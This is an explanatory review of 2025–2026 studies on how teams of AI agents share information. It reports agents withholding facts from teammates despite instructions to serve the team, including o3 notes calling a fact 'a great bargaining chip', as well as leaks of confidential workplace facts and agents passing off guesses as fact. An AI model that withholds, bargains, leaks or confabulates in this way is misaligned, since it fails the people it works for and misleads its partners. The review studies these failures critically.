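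The other scores show that the problem persisted among models in use in 2026. Anthropic describes performance as improving with a model's intelligence, but with one model far ahead of the rest, it is hard to tell how steady that improvement is. The article also does not give the prompts or the number of rounds. Mythos 5 may volunteer more facts than the others, or it may be more willing to change its vote when a single colleague mentions something new.

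Other companies' models also scored much lower after group discussion than with full information. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, ran HiddenBench on 12 models with a fixed speaking order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored 7.7% before discussion and 43.1% after it, compared with 95.4% with full information. The much smaller Mistral-24B did slightly better in groups, at 46.7%. There seem to be no published hidden-profile scores yet for the strongest models released since Mythos 5.

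### Sharing only what supports one's own answer

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked more closely at which facts agents share. They ran nine models, including gpt-5.6-luna and gemini-3.8-flash, in August and September 2026. In their own task, five agents choose between two job candidates, and the better candidate is the one with more positive findings.

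In the hardest version, every agent reads a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Each agent also has three private notes, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Each agent therefore sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, but all the findings together favour the stronger by 11 to 8.

The discussion lasts three rounds, and each agent may reveal one note per round, so the group has time to share everything. But if each agent reveals only the note that supports its current choice, every agent sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and the group becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

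The reasoning models tended to share selectively in this way. They used the evidence well when enough of it was shared, but GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model from 2024, more often shared enough and gained more from discussion. Groups of the newer models also gained more when reasoning was switched off. An agent that picks notes only to justify its vote would share the same ones, so these results don't show that the models deliberately hid anything.

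Mansuri and colleagues also modelled how opinions spread. Suppose nearly everyone in a large group is wrong. An agent that privately has the right answer sees a majority against it, and with probability *c* it states the majority's answer instead of its own. If it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*. If it states its own view, others may reconsider, and γ measures how much more often reconsidering leads to the right answer than to the wrong one. Each round then multiplies the number of correct agents by

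1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The correct minority grows if *c*, the rate at which agents give in, is below γ/(γ + *a*), or about 0.55 when γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. With these values, the minority grows by 16% a round at first if agents give in 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they give in 70% of the time.

Groups further above their threshold did gain less from discussion in the hiring task, in HiddenBench and in a test of medical diagnosis, but the pattern was unclear on a set of multi-step questions. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority, because it tracks only opinions. In the real discussions, a newly revealed fact could change votes even when almost nobody had argued for the right answer.

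Discussion produced large gains in HiddenBench, where Mansuri and colleagues told every agent that the others had private information and gave each one a chance to reveal its own clue in every round. Newer models may therefore pool facts much better when the set-up makes the need to share obvious. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of telling agents about the private information from the effect of repeatedly inviting them to share.

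### When the answer depends less on pooling

In hidden-profile tasks, every wrong answer is tempting and nearly every private fact is decisive. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used less extreme tasks in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, dividing patient records and disaster reports among agents by subject. They scored each group on its decision and on how completely it reconstructed the original record.

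When all the facts were reliable, scattering them lowered decision accuracy by only 6.9% and 12.4% in the two settings compared, relative to an agent with the full record, but it lowered the score for reconstructing the record by about 34% in both. For example, a medical team could choose the right antibiotic today without anyone mentioning a kidney problem that will matter for next week's prescription.

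When Wan and colleagues planted false evidence in the shared notes and in one agent's private notes, GPT, Gemini and Qwen models made the right decision 64.7% of the time on average, but scored only 43.1% for reconstructing the record. The researchers also wrote broader clinical plans using records that still contained errors, and 43% of these plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct record.

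## Withholding when helping costs nothing

In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, models left direct requests unanswered even though helping was free. Members of the hidden-profile groups may have left facts unshared because nobody asked for them, but that can't explain these unanswered requests. In a summary for general readers, the researchers wrote that many of the models "refused" to help.

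Someone can leave a request unanswered without refusing it. Suppose Omar sends Ruth a note asking about allergies. If Ruth reads it and chooses not to share what she knows, she is *unwilling* to help. If the note arrives with thirty others and she loses track of it, she is *unable* to help, at least under those conditions. Both cases count as withheld information, but a reward for answering might persuade Ruth in the first case, while in the second she needs fewer notes or a better way to sort them.

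### A company with a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model play employees of an invented company for 20 rounds. There are 100 facts about the company, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with ten of them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four facts picked at random. A public directory lists which agent holds each fact.

The agents take turns in a random order each round. In one turn, an agent can request facts, send facts and submit finished tasks any number of times. An agent that sends a fact keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, and the prompt includes an instruction for every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason either to send or to withhold a fact, while an agent that followed the instruction would always send it.

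The best possible score follows from the timing:

1. In one round, an agent requests every fact it lacks, and the holders send them.
2. In the next round, it submits both tasks and receives two new ones. It has to choose all its actions for a turn at once, so it can't request facts for the new tasks until the round after.
3. Each agent therefore finishes two tasks every two rounds. Over 20 rounds, the team finishes 10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 cycles = 200 tasks.

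This assumes that every answer arrives before the asker's next turn. The simple program used as the ceiling averaged slightly more, 204 tasks, because facts spread as agents share them, so an agent sometimes already has every fact a new task needs.

### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions of the game to separate unwillingness from inability. In one, software requests every missing fact from its holders, and the agents decide whether to answer. In the other, software answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. The table gives the tasks finished as a percentage of the ceiling, averaged over five runs. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

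| Model | Ordinary game | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash did well only when software did the asking, so it seems to share readily but to be poor at asking or submitting. OpenAI's o3 shows the opposite pattern. It reached 94.9% when software answered its requests, so it can ask and submit almost perfectly, but it reached only 15.2% when it had to answer other agents' requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini understood the task and chose not to share.

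### Why o3-mini got worse

Unwillingness alone doesn't explain o3-mini's results, since it answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game. Having software make the requests should have helped a model that answered so often, but its score fell by two thirds.

| Model | Requests answered: ordinary game | Requests answered: software asks | Ready tasks submitted: ordinary game | Ready tasks submitted: software asks |
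|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

Withholding could explain some of the fall. A task needs four facts, so even a small chance of withholding each one makes a missing fact much more likely. If holders answer each request with probability 0.946, they supply all four facts about 80% of the time (0.946⁴). At 0.765, that drops to 34%.

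But o3-mini also stopped submitting many tasks for which it had all the facts. Submitting a ready task earns money for both the agent and the team, so neither a selfish nor a cooperative agent has a reason to hold it back. Unwillingness explains GPT-5-mini's results even less well, because it answered a larger share of requests when software made them but finished half as many tasks.

Another possible explanation is overload, since an agent with many requests to answer may miss some of them and forget to submit its own work. At the start, an agent holds a tenth of the facts, so it lacks about seven of the eight that its two tasks need. The software requests all of the missing facts, so each agent also receives about seven requests a round. In the ordinary game, o3-mini teams sent only about 450 messages, requests and answers combined. That is a little over two per agent per round, although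 one message can cover several facts.

However, two small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, did much better when software made the requests. If overload explains the fall, some models must be much more vulnerable to it than others.

In an appendix, Yadav and colleagues doubled the team to 20 agents and concluded that agents struggle to process requests and submit tasks in time when they have more partners. The figures don't support this well. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted appears to drop from 95.4% to 46.8%. But 46.8% is also the number of tasks the larger team finished (187) divided by the number a perfect team could finish (400), and the figures for all eight models match in the same way. The comparison therefore seems to mix two measures. Dividing finished tasks by possible tasks for both team sizes gives a much smaller drop for o3-mini, from 51.4% to 46.8%.

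The response rates in that comparison are also doubtful. For all eight models and the perfect program, the rate with 20 agents is 0.85 times the rate with ten, apart from rounding. Separate measurements would almost never give such a constant ratio, so these figures look like they came from a fixed adjustment. Doubling the team also doesn't necessarily give each agent more requests to answer, because the added agents answer requests as well as make them.

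Even the 94.6% is uncertain, because another table in the appendix gives o3-mini's response rate as 70.5% for what appear to be the same runs. If 70.5% is right, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of requests when software made them, and withholding explains even less of the fall.

A low response rate is weak evidence of withholding. If an agent asks three others for a fact they all hold and one replies, the agent has what it needs, but two of its requests count as unanswered. In one version of the game, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 56.9% of requests and still finished 82% of the possible tasks.

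A better test would vary only the number of requests. An overloaded agent would answer a smaller share of seven requests than of two, while an agent that didn't want to help would neglect about the same share of each. Perrault and Wilder (2026) recommend experiments of this general kind in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They distinguish how much an agent wants to cooperate from whether it has the means to, and argue that researchers should create conditions in which competing explanations predict different behaviour.

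### Bargaining in the agents' notes

In each turn, an agent also fills in a "private thoughts" field. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding facts, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a fact "a great bargaining chip".

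This is the best evidence of deliberate withholding, at least for o3. It doesn't extend to o3-mini, which used bargaining phrases in only 0.1% of its notes even though it scored almost as badly as o3 when software made the requests. o3-mini averaged just 27 tasks in the runs that produced those notes, so good results can't explain why it used so few bargaining phrases.

Yadav and colleagues accept that a model's notes may rationalise a choice instead of causing it. The response format makes this more likely, because the model writes its notes after listing its actions. The notes could still affect later rounds, since each prompt includes the agent's earlier notes.

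Bargaining also doesn't show that o3 wanted the team to do badly. The paper describes the game as free of financial framing, but the prompt presents the agents as company employees and lists each one's revenue in dollars. An agent might assume that employees of such a company normally trade for facts. Once one agent asks for something in return, partners who read its message may start doing the same, especially since all ten agents are the same model.

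Another experiment suggests that agents do pick up habits this way. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points over ten rounds. When the researchers scripted the earlier rounds, all fifteen models tended to follow what their group had done, even if that meant favouring the other group. According to the study, favouritism also appeared large mostly because the agents gave up nothing by their choice. Agents in the company game gave up nothing by sharing either, so their choices there may be a poor guide to what they would do if they had more to lose.

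### A protocol, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the ordinary game:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks as soon as they were ready.
- A bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each fact it shared truthfully, a tenth of what a task earns.
- A hidden scoreboard kept agents from seeing one another's revenue.

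| Model | Tasks finished: no change | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden scoreboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
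| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

With the bonus for sharing, o3 finished almost three times as many tasks, though still only about half of what was possible. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that o3 had lacked a reason to share. But the bonus ought to have affected sharing most, and the proportion of requests o3 answered rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the proportion of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%.

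One possible explanation is that o3 had distrusted its partners. Agents can change a fact's value before sending it, and a task submitted with a changed value earns half as much. The bonus rewarded only truthful sharing, so it might have made agents more willing to rely on the facts they received. Distrust would also fit o3's success when software supplied every answer truthfully. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows that agents can fail to finish tasks for reasons other than unwillingness to share or lack of skill.

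The protocol's effects don't fit the diagnosis neatly either. Yadav and colleagues describe it as a remedy for models that lack competence, but one of the models it helped most was GPT-5-mini, which already seemed competent because it had reached 95.3% when software answered its requests. The protocol tells agents to send what others request, so it may have helped by making clear that the team expected them to share without bargaining. The bonus could have conveyed the same thing.

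The third change removed the scoreboard, public system messages and each agent's record of its own earlier notes. The improvements for seven of the models could therefore come from less rivalry, a shorter prompt or the loss of notes about bargaining. Claude Sonnet 4 finished about 20 fewer tasks, but the margins of error overlap, so that drop could be due to chance.

### Capability and willingness to share

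The study's title raises the question of whether more capable models are less cooperative, but its data show no clear relationship. The models' scores in the game had a correlation of 0.16 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive.

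The claim relies heavily on o3 doing worse than the weaker o3-mini. In other pairs from the same company, the stronger model did far better, as with Gemini-2.5-Pro over Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini over GPT-4.1-mini. The score in the ordinary game also combines sharing with asking and submitting, so it doesn't measure cooperation alone.

A model's maker predicts the results better. When software sent the requests, the four OpenAI models scored between 15% and 30%, and the four from other companies scored between 70% and 99%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 25 models. They played the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the maker explained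 more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperating reduces a player's own earnings in that game, so the finding may not apply to teams with a shared goal.

Cooperation rates can change quickly as new models are released. Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

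Nobody seems to have published a replication of the company game or a direct reply to it, but capability helped in several related experiments. van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated another test of cooperation and found that models trained for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave pairs of agents 32 kinds of task that one agent could solve if it had all the facts. Across 11 models, the loss from splitting the facts between two agents shrank steadily as capability rose, and the weakest models lost about half their score. In the failed conversations, agents often invented facts, didn't ask for what they lacked or didn't combine what each had said, so the experiment concerns ability more than willingness.

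*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing willingness, using 13 models current in November 2026. Five copies of the same model each had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test a function at only eight points. If they pooled their tests, they could see up to 40 points per function. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't mention other agents or ask anyone to use the board.

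Models that did better alone mostly posted more. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Luna posted nothing, GPT-5.6 Terra posted about 7 messages per run, GPT-6.1 Sol about 28 and GPT-6 Astra about 35. Google's Argon 4 posted about 29 and gained the most, scoring 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it, where 1 is perfect. But capability wasn't the only influence. Claude Fable 5.1 did nearly as well alone as Argon 4 but posted only about 5 messages, and Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted none.

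Nobody had asked those three Claude models for anything, so their silence was not a refusal. The older Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the best sharers in the company game, where other agents sent it requests. Whether a model answers requests may have little to do with whether it volunteers facts.

Whether a model volunteers information can also depend on its working habits. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save results to a store that the prompt described as being for their own convenience. They didn't know that they had a partner, which could read whatever they saved. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano always saved the intermediate result the partner needed, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 cases, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100. When the researchers removed a general instruction about workflow, three quarters of the GPT-6 Astra agents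 that found the store empty never saved their own result. The agents that didn't save the result can't have been unwilling to help their partner, because they didn't know it existed.

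## What agents tell each other, and what they assume about partners

A message can reach the right partner in time and still be useless because it is false or too vague to act on. Several experiments from 2026 examine what agents put in their messages and what they assume about the partners who read them.

### Four maxims for a useful message

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice described four maxims that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to follow. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) applies them to teams of language models. The table shows how Ruth, who knows that the guest is allergic to nuts, could break each maxim in a message to Omar.

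| Maxim | What it asks of the speaker | A message that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | "The guest has an allergy" |
| Quality | Say only what you believe is true | "The guest is allergic to shellfish" |
| Relation | Be relevant | "The sheets are clean" |
| Manner | Be clear | "Don't use what's in the jar" |

Omar can't check any of this from the kitchen. From "The guest has an allergy", he at least learns that he is missing information, so he might leave out every common allergen. "Don't use what's in the jar" works if the kitchen has only one jar. The message about shellfish is more dangerous because it is wrong, and Omar couldn't discover that in the kitchen even by thinking carefully. The message about the sheets is true, but it uses up Ruth's only chance to write.

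"Flouting" a maxim often means breaking it openly to hint at something, as in irony. VanderHoeven and colleagues use the word for accidental lapses by the models.

### Better messages, less progress

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, March 2026) tests messages in a building task. Three *directors* each see one side of a target made of coloured blocks, up to three layers high on a three-by-three board. A *builder* sees the board and the directors' messages but not the target. On each of 20 turns, one to three directors write, and then the builder places a block, removes one or asks for clarification.

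Each of fifteen models played the directors on the same 20 targets, and GPT-4o-mini was always the builder. Each turn, software gave the builder up to five moves that would bring the building closer to the target, so that GPT-4o-mini's own weaknesses would matter less.

Each director writes private reasoning before its message. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then made three separate judgments:

- **Reasoning:** Did the director correctly identify a missing block, including its size and layer?
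- **Single message:** Did the message add something new, use what only that director could see, and acknowledge any conflict with the other directors?
- **All messages together:** Could a sensible builder work out at least one correct move from them?

The seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open-weight ones on reasoning (0.83 against 0.66) and on single messages (0.64 against 0.50). But the proprietary models' teams made less progress, averaging 0.39 against 0.53 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the target. Gemini-3-Flash made the most progress at 0.675, followed by the small open-weight model Mistral-7B at 0.631. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.285.

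Reasoning and single messages scored about the same whether or not the builder then made one of the recommended moves. The score for all the messages together was much lower when the builder didn't. Nath and colleagues conclude that a team's messages have to be judged together, which is reasonable, but the joint score measures almost the same thing as the outcome it is supposed to explain.

The weaker teams wasted many turns on removals. About 95% of the recommended moves were placements, yet teams directed by Gemini-2.5-Flash tried to remove a block on 47% of turns, or about nine out of 20, which left at most 11 for placing blocks. Each director may notice a different fault, and the builder can deal with only one at a time. Some teams removed too much even early on, before many mistakes had built up.

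Directors that made more use of their own view also tended to ask for more removals. Nath and colleagues argue that this is how better individual messages led to worse buildings. The pattern is consistent with their explanation, but 15 models are too few to establish the causal chain.

The list of good moves may also have distorted the ranking. A builder that ignored the directors and picked from the list would make progress on every turn. Vague directors might therefore do less damage than precise but mistaken ones that persuade the builder to try a move that isn't on the list. Many failed moves had the wrong layer, which points to poor spatial reasoning as well as poor communication.

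The time limit was tight by human standards. Nath and colleagues describe a game in which people doing a similar task took 23 turns of talk to decide on a single move.

### Which lapses a builder can repair

VanderHoeven and colleagues used the same building task in July 2026 to ask what makes a message *actionable*. Let *U* be everything a message could be taken to claim, *D* everything that is true of the director's view, and *W* everything that is already true on the board. A message is fully actionable if it meets two conditions:

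1. Every claim in *U* is also in *D*, and at least one of them is not yet in *W*.
2. The number of claims in both *U* and *D*, divided by the number in *U* or in the part of *D* still missing from the board, equals 1.

Suppose a director can see that four blocks are missing, and each block counts as one claim. A message that describes all four scores 4/4 on the second condition, and a message that describes only one scores 1/4. If the one-block message also mentions a block that doesn't belong there, its score drops to 1/5.

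The definition is stricter than the task requires. The builder can place only one block per turn, so the message that scores 1/4 may be the easiest to act on.

VanderHoeven and colleagues predict that false or irrelevant messages will make moves fail, because these messages break the first condition and no listener can repair them. They expect long or ambiguous messages to lead to legal moves that are sometimes wrong, and a better listener to recover more of the meaning. But the formulas don't separate the two groups this clearly, because a long or ambiguous message also breaks the first condition if it adds a claim, or allows a second reading, that is untrue of the director's view.

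The experiments mostly fit the prediction. The builders were GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, working with directors that included those two models and versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

| Lapse | How the researchers identified it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False | Wrong colour, size or layer | More moves failed; GPT-5.4-mini found more legal moves, but they were no closer to what the director meant |
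| Irrelevant | An instruction about a wall that was already complete | More moves failed with both builders |
| Too long | Number of words | More moves failed with GPT-4.1-mini, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini |
| Unclear | Two instructions in one turn | Almost no effect on either builder |

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the lapses in this order of severity, but their ranking is based on statistical significance, which also depends on the amount of data. The last row is a weak test of ambiguity because two instructions can both be clear. Message length also doesn't show what happens when a director says too little.

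The study's full-information baselines raise a larger doubt about how much separating the views hurt the teams. Starting with about 30% of the building in place on average, a single GPT-4.1-mini builder that saw all three sides and had a list of correct moves raised completion by 62 percentage points. When directors gave the instructions, completion rose by only 10 points if every agent could see all three sides and by 6 if the views were separated.

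The 4-point difference between the last two results is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points, so this model had most of its difficulty even when everyone had all the facts. Talking to directors may explain much of the fall from 62 points to 10, but the single builder also had the list of correct moves, which the larger team apparently did not.

GPT-4.1-mini gained an average of 5.8 points when it had a tool for testing each instruction before acting, and 1.4 points when it didn't. Adding a prompt based on Grice's maxims raised the average gain to 8.7 points with the tool, but the team made no progress without it. The tool estimates how much a move would advance the building, so it also gives the builder information about the hidden target. Each average comes from 40 games.

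### Robots that discuss things nobody has seen

The directors in the building task always have an accurate picture to describe. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, May 2026) studies agents that have to talk while they are still finding out where things are. A four-legged robot and a simulated person do chores in a simulated house. They start in different rooms, and only the simulated person can clean, fill or switch on objects.

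The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A conflict means that both agents chose the same new action on the same object at the same moment.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Conflicts | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Each message uses up an action | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| The same, with a prompt that encourages talk | 47.1% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
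| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |
| The same, with a prompt that encourages talk | 39.2% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

The silent pairs constantly duplicated each other's choices but completed the most tasks. Duplication wastes time, but the work still gets done. Talking pairs rarely chose the same action, but they sometimes agreed on things that weren't true.

In one task, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway, then put them on a dining-room chair. In its first message, the robot reported that the kettle was already in the entryway, although nobody had moved it. Its partner had looked for the kettle without finding it, but confirmed the report anyway. When the robot then wrote that it couldn't find the kettle, the partner replied that this step was complete. They gave up on the other two objects, and the partner finally announced that it was placing the kettle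 on a chair. The pair completed none of the task, while a silent pair completed 83% of it. An agent in EnactToM made a similar mistake when it passed on a guessed cabinet number as fact.

Messages could also help. In another task, the robot put a toy pineapple on a kitchen counter, then told its partner which counter it had used and what to put next to the pineapple. The pair completed the whole task, while a silent pair completed a third of it.

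When each message used up an action, 66% of the objects that agents mentioned were ones neither agent had seen. Only 12% were objects that the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lower success to mentions of unseen objects, but the 66% includes objects that an agent planned to look for. It therefore doesn't separate sensible plans, such as finding a kettle that the instructions mention, from unfounded reports that the kettle has already moved.

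The researchers also measured whether messages brought the agents' beliefs closer together. Messages seemed to drive beliefs apart, unless the researchers left out objects that neither agent had seen. But the measure adds an unseen object to the listener's beliefs and not to the speaker's, so it would record a disagreement about the kettle even though the agents had come to share the same false belief.

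The size of the drop in success is uncertain. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe samples of 100 and 80 tasks, but the success rates in their table are possible with 51 tasks and not with 100 or 80. Success also fell by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for every model, but 5 points is four tasks out of 80, which could easily be chance. The study is better evidence that these older models gained nothing overall from talking than of how much they lost.

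### Sharing facts without conversation

In October 2026, Szlatincsán and colleagues used the same collection of household tasks with agents that couldn't send messages. When two agents were in the same room, software could copy each one's knowledge of objects to the other, show each one what its partner was doing, or do both. The copied facts came directly from the simulator, so they couldn't include objects an agent had made up.

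Each combination ran once on 1,000 tasks. The table gives the percentage completed when agents did not have to predict their partner's next action.

| Model | Neither | Object knowledge | Partner's activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 54.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 82.4 |

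The differences for the three stronger models are small enough to be due to chance. Sharing mainly saved effort. Copying object knowledge shortened tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek. Showing DeepSeek its partner's activity cut its unnecessary rearranging from 38% to 28%.

The smallest model did worse when it received only object knowledge. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that it couldn't identify who had moved an object that appeared in a new place, because the copied facts didn't include their source. They didn't test this explanation, but it would fit with the model doing better when it could also see its partner's activity.

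Having to predict a partner's next action usually lowered success, but DeepSeek's success rate fell less when it had more information. The drop was 7.1 percentage points with neither source of information and 2.4 with both. An agent that predicts from little information may leave a job for a partner who isn't going to do it.

The agents also showed less foresight than it first appeared. An agent that sees its partner walking can answer "walking" without working out what comes next. When Szlatincsán and colleagues stopped counting such answers as correct, accuracy on the type of action fell by about a third. When Llama-3.1-70B could see the whole house, seeing its partner's activity made it better at naming the current or next action but no better at predicting the next one.

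Most of the duplicated work remained even when the two Llama models could see every object at all times. The smaller model still expended 94% as much unnecessary effort as before, and the larger one 86%. Agents may have needed to know each other's plans, which they had no way to share. The experiment can't fully isolate the value of seeing a partner's activity, because that option also showed the agent the objects its partner could currently see.

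### Facts that only some colleagues should hear

At work, some facts have to reach one colleague and stay hidden from another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents can manage this in 160 invented workplace scenarios, each with three to five agents. Agents can write to everyone or send a private message. Each agent is told which facts it may share publicly, which it may share only in private, and which it may not share at all. A directory suggests who knows about which subject.

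In one scenario, a manager, a human-resources agent and a finance agent plan redundancies. The manager mistakenly asks finance about redundancy policy, although human resources has the answer. The human-resources agent then posts in the public channel that a particular employee is on protected leave, revealing this to people who must not know it.

YS and colleagues tried several aids. With a *coach*, a separate call to the same model before each turn writes a note about what the other agents know and want, and about any privacy risks. *Belief tracking* keeps a running record of the same kinds of information. The overall score, out of 100, combines sharing, asking, speed and privacy.

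| Model | Leak rate, no aid | Leak rate, coach | Overall, no aid | Overall, coach | Overall, belief tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 1.9% | 15.3 | 31.9 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.6% | 7.6% | 39.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 52.6 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.3% | 6.7% | 37.9 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5% | 3.1% | 19.6 | 29.8 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 23.9 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

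Across all six models, at least one leak occurred in 30.9% of scenarios without an aid and in 12.8% with the coach. According to the paper's abstract, the coach raised GPT-4o's overall score to 40%, but in the detailed results 40% is the score for belief tracking. For GPT-5, a simpler checklist about goals and privacy reduced leaks to 3.8%, a lower rate than with the coach. The coach also gives a model extra time to reason, so its benefit may not come only from thinking about the other agents.

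A low leak rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B leaked least, but they sometimes answered in the wrong format or addressed messages to the wrong names.

Every model scored poorly at asking the right colleague the right question, between 0.13 and 0.32 out of 1. YS and colleagues call this the main bottleneck. But the score includes only deliberate questions, and agents don't need to ask for facts their colleagues have already volunteered. GPT-5's agents usually received the facts they needed almost at once, so the score may understate how well they managed.

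The agents' aims also didn't fully match. Some agents' objectives included hints about their colleagues' secrets to encourage probing, so some leaks may reflect pressure from a partner as well as poor judgement about who should know what. GPT-5.2 helped write the scenarios, which people reviewed, and also scored the conversations.

### Whether more talk helps

These experiments give conflicting results on whether more communication helps. In the household test with messages, each change that increased talk lowered the success rate. But in the workplace scenarios, the coach led GPT-4o to share more of what it should and to leak less. Forced disclosure also greatly improved the performance of the groups that Li and colleagues tested on hidden profiles.

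One likely reason is that the agents had different kinds of information to share. In the workplace scenarios and hidden profiles, each agent starts with a written list of true facts that its partners can't find for themselves. The household agents start with few useful facts and can find objects by looking, so their messages add less and are more likely to be wrong. The building task lies between these cases, because a director sees accurate information but has to interpret it before describing it.

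Even when agents have useful facts, long conversations may add little. The workplace conversations lasted about 18 rounds, but agents did most of their learning in the first four. After that, they mostly repeated themselves or said little of substance. Extra words hurt GPT-4.1-mini as a builder but had no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Nobody has yet varied the amount of talk, the accuracy of the senders' facts and the strength of the model in one experiment.

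### Assuming that a partner knows what you know

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., July 2026) tested what models assume about a partner when they can't communicate. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. They have to find a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out to both.

For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what:

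- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always made the expected choice in the first two cases. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other, though random choices would succeed 6% of the time. The player who knew more usually caused the failure by choosing "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon also knew about the tailor. People make a similar mistake when they reach for an object that the speaker can't see.

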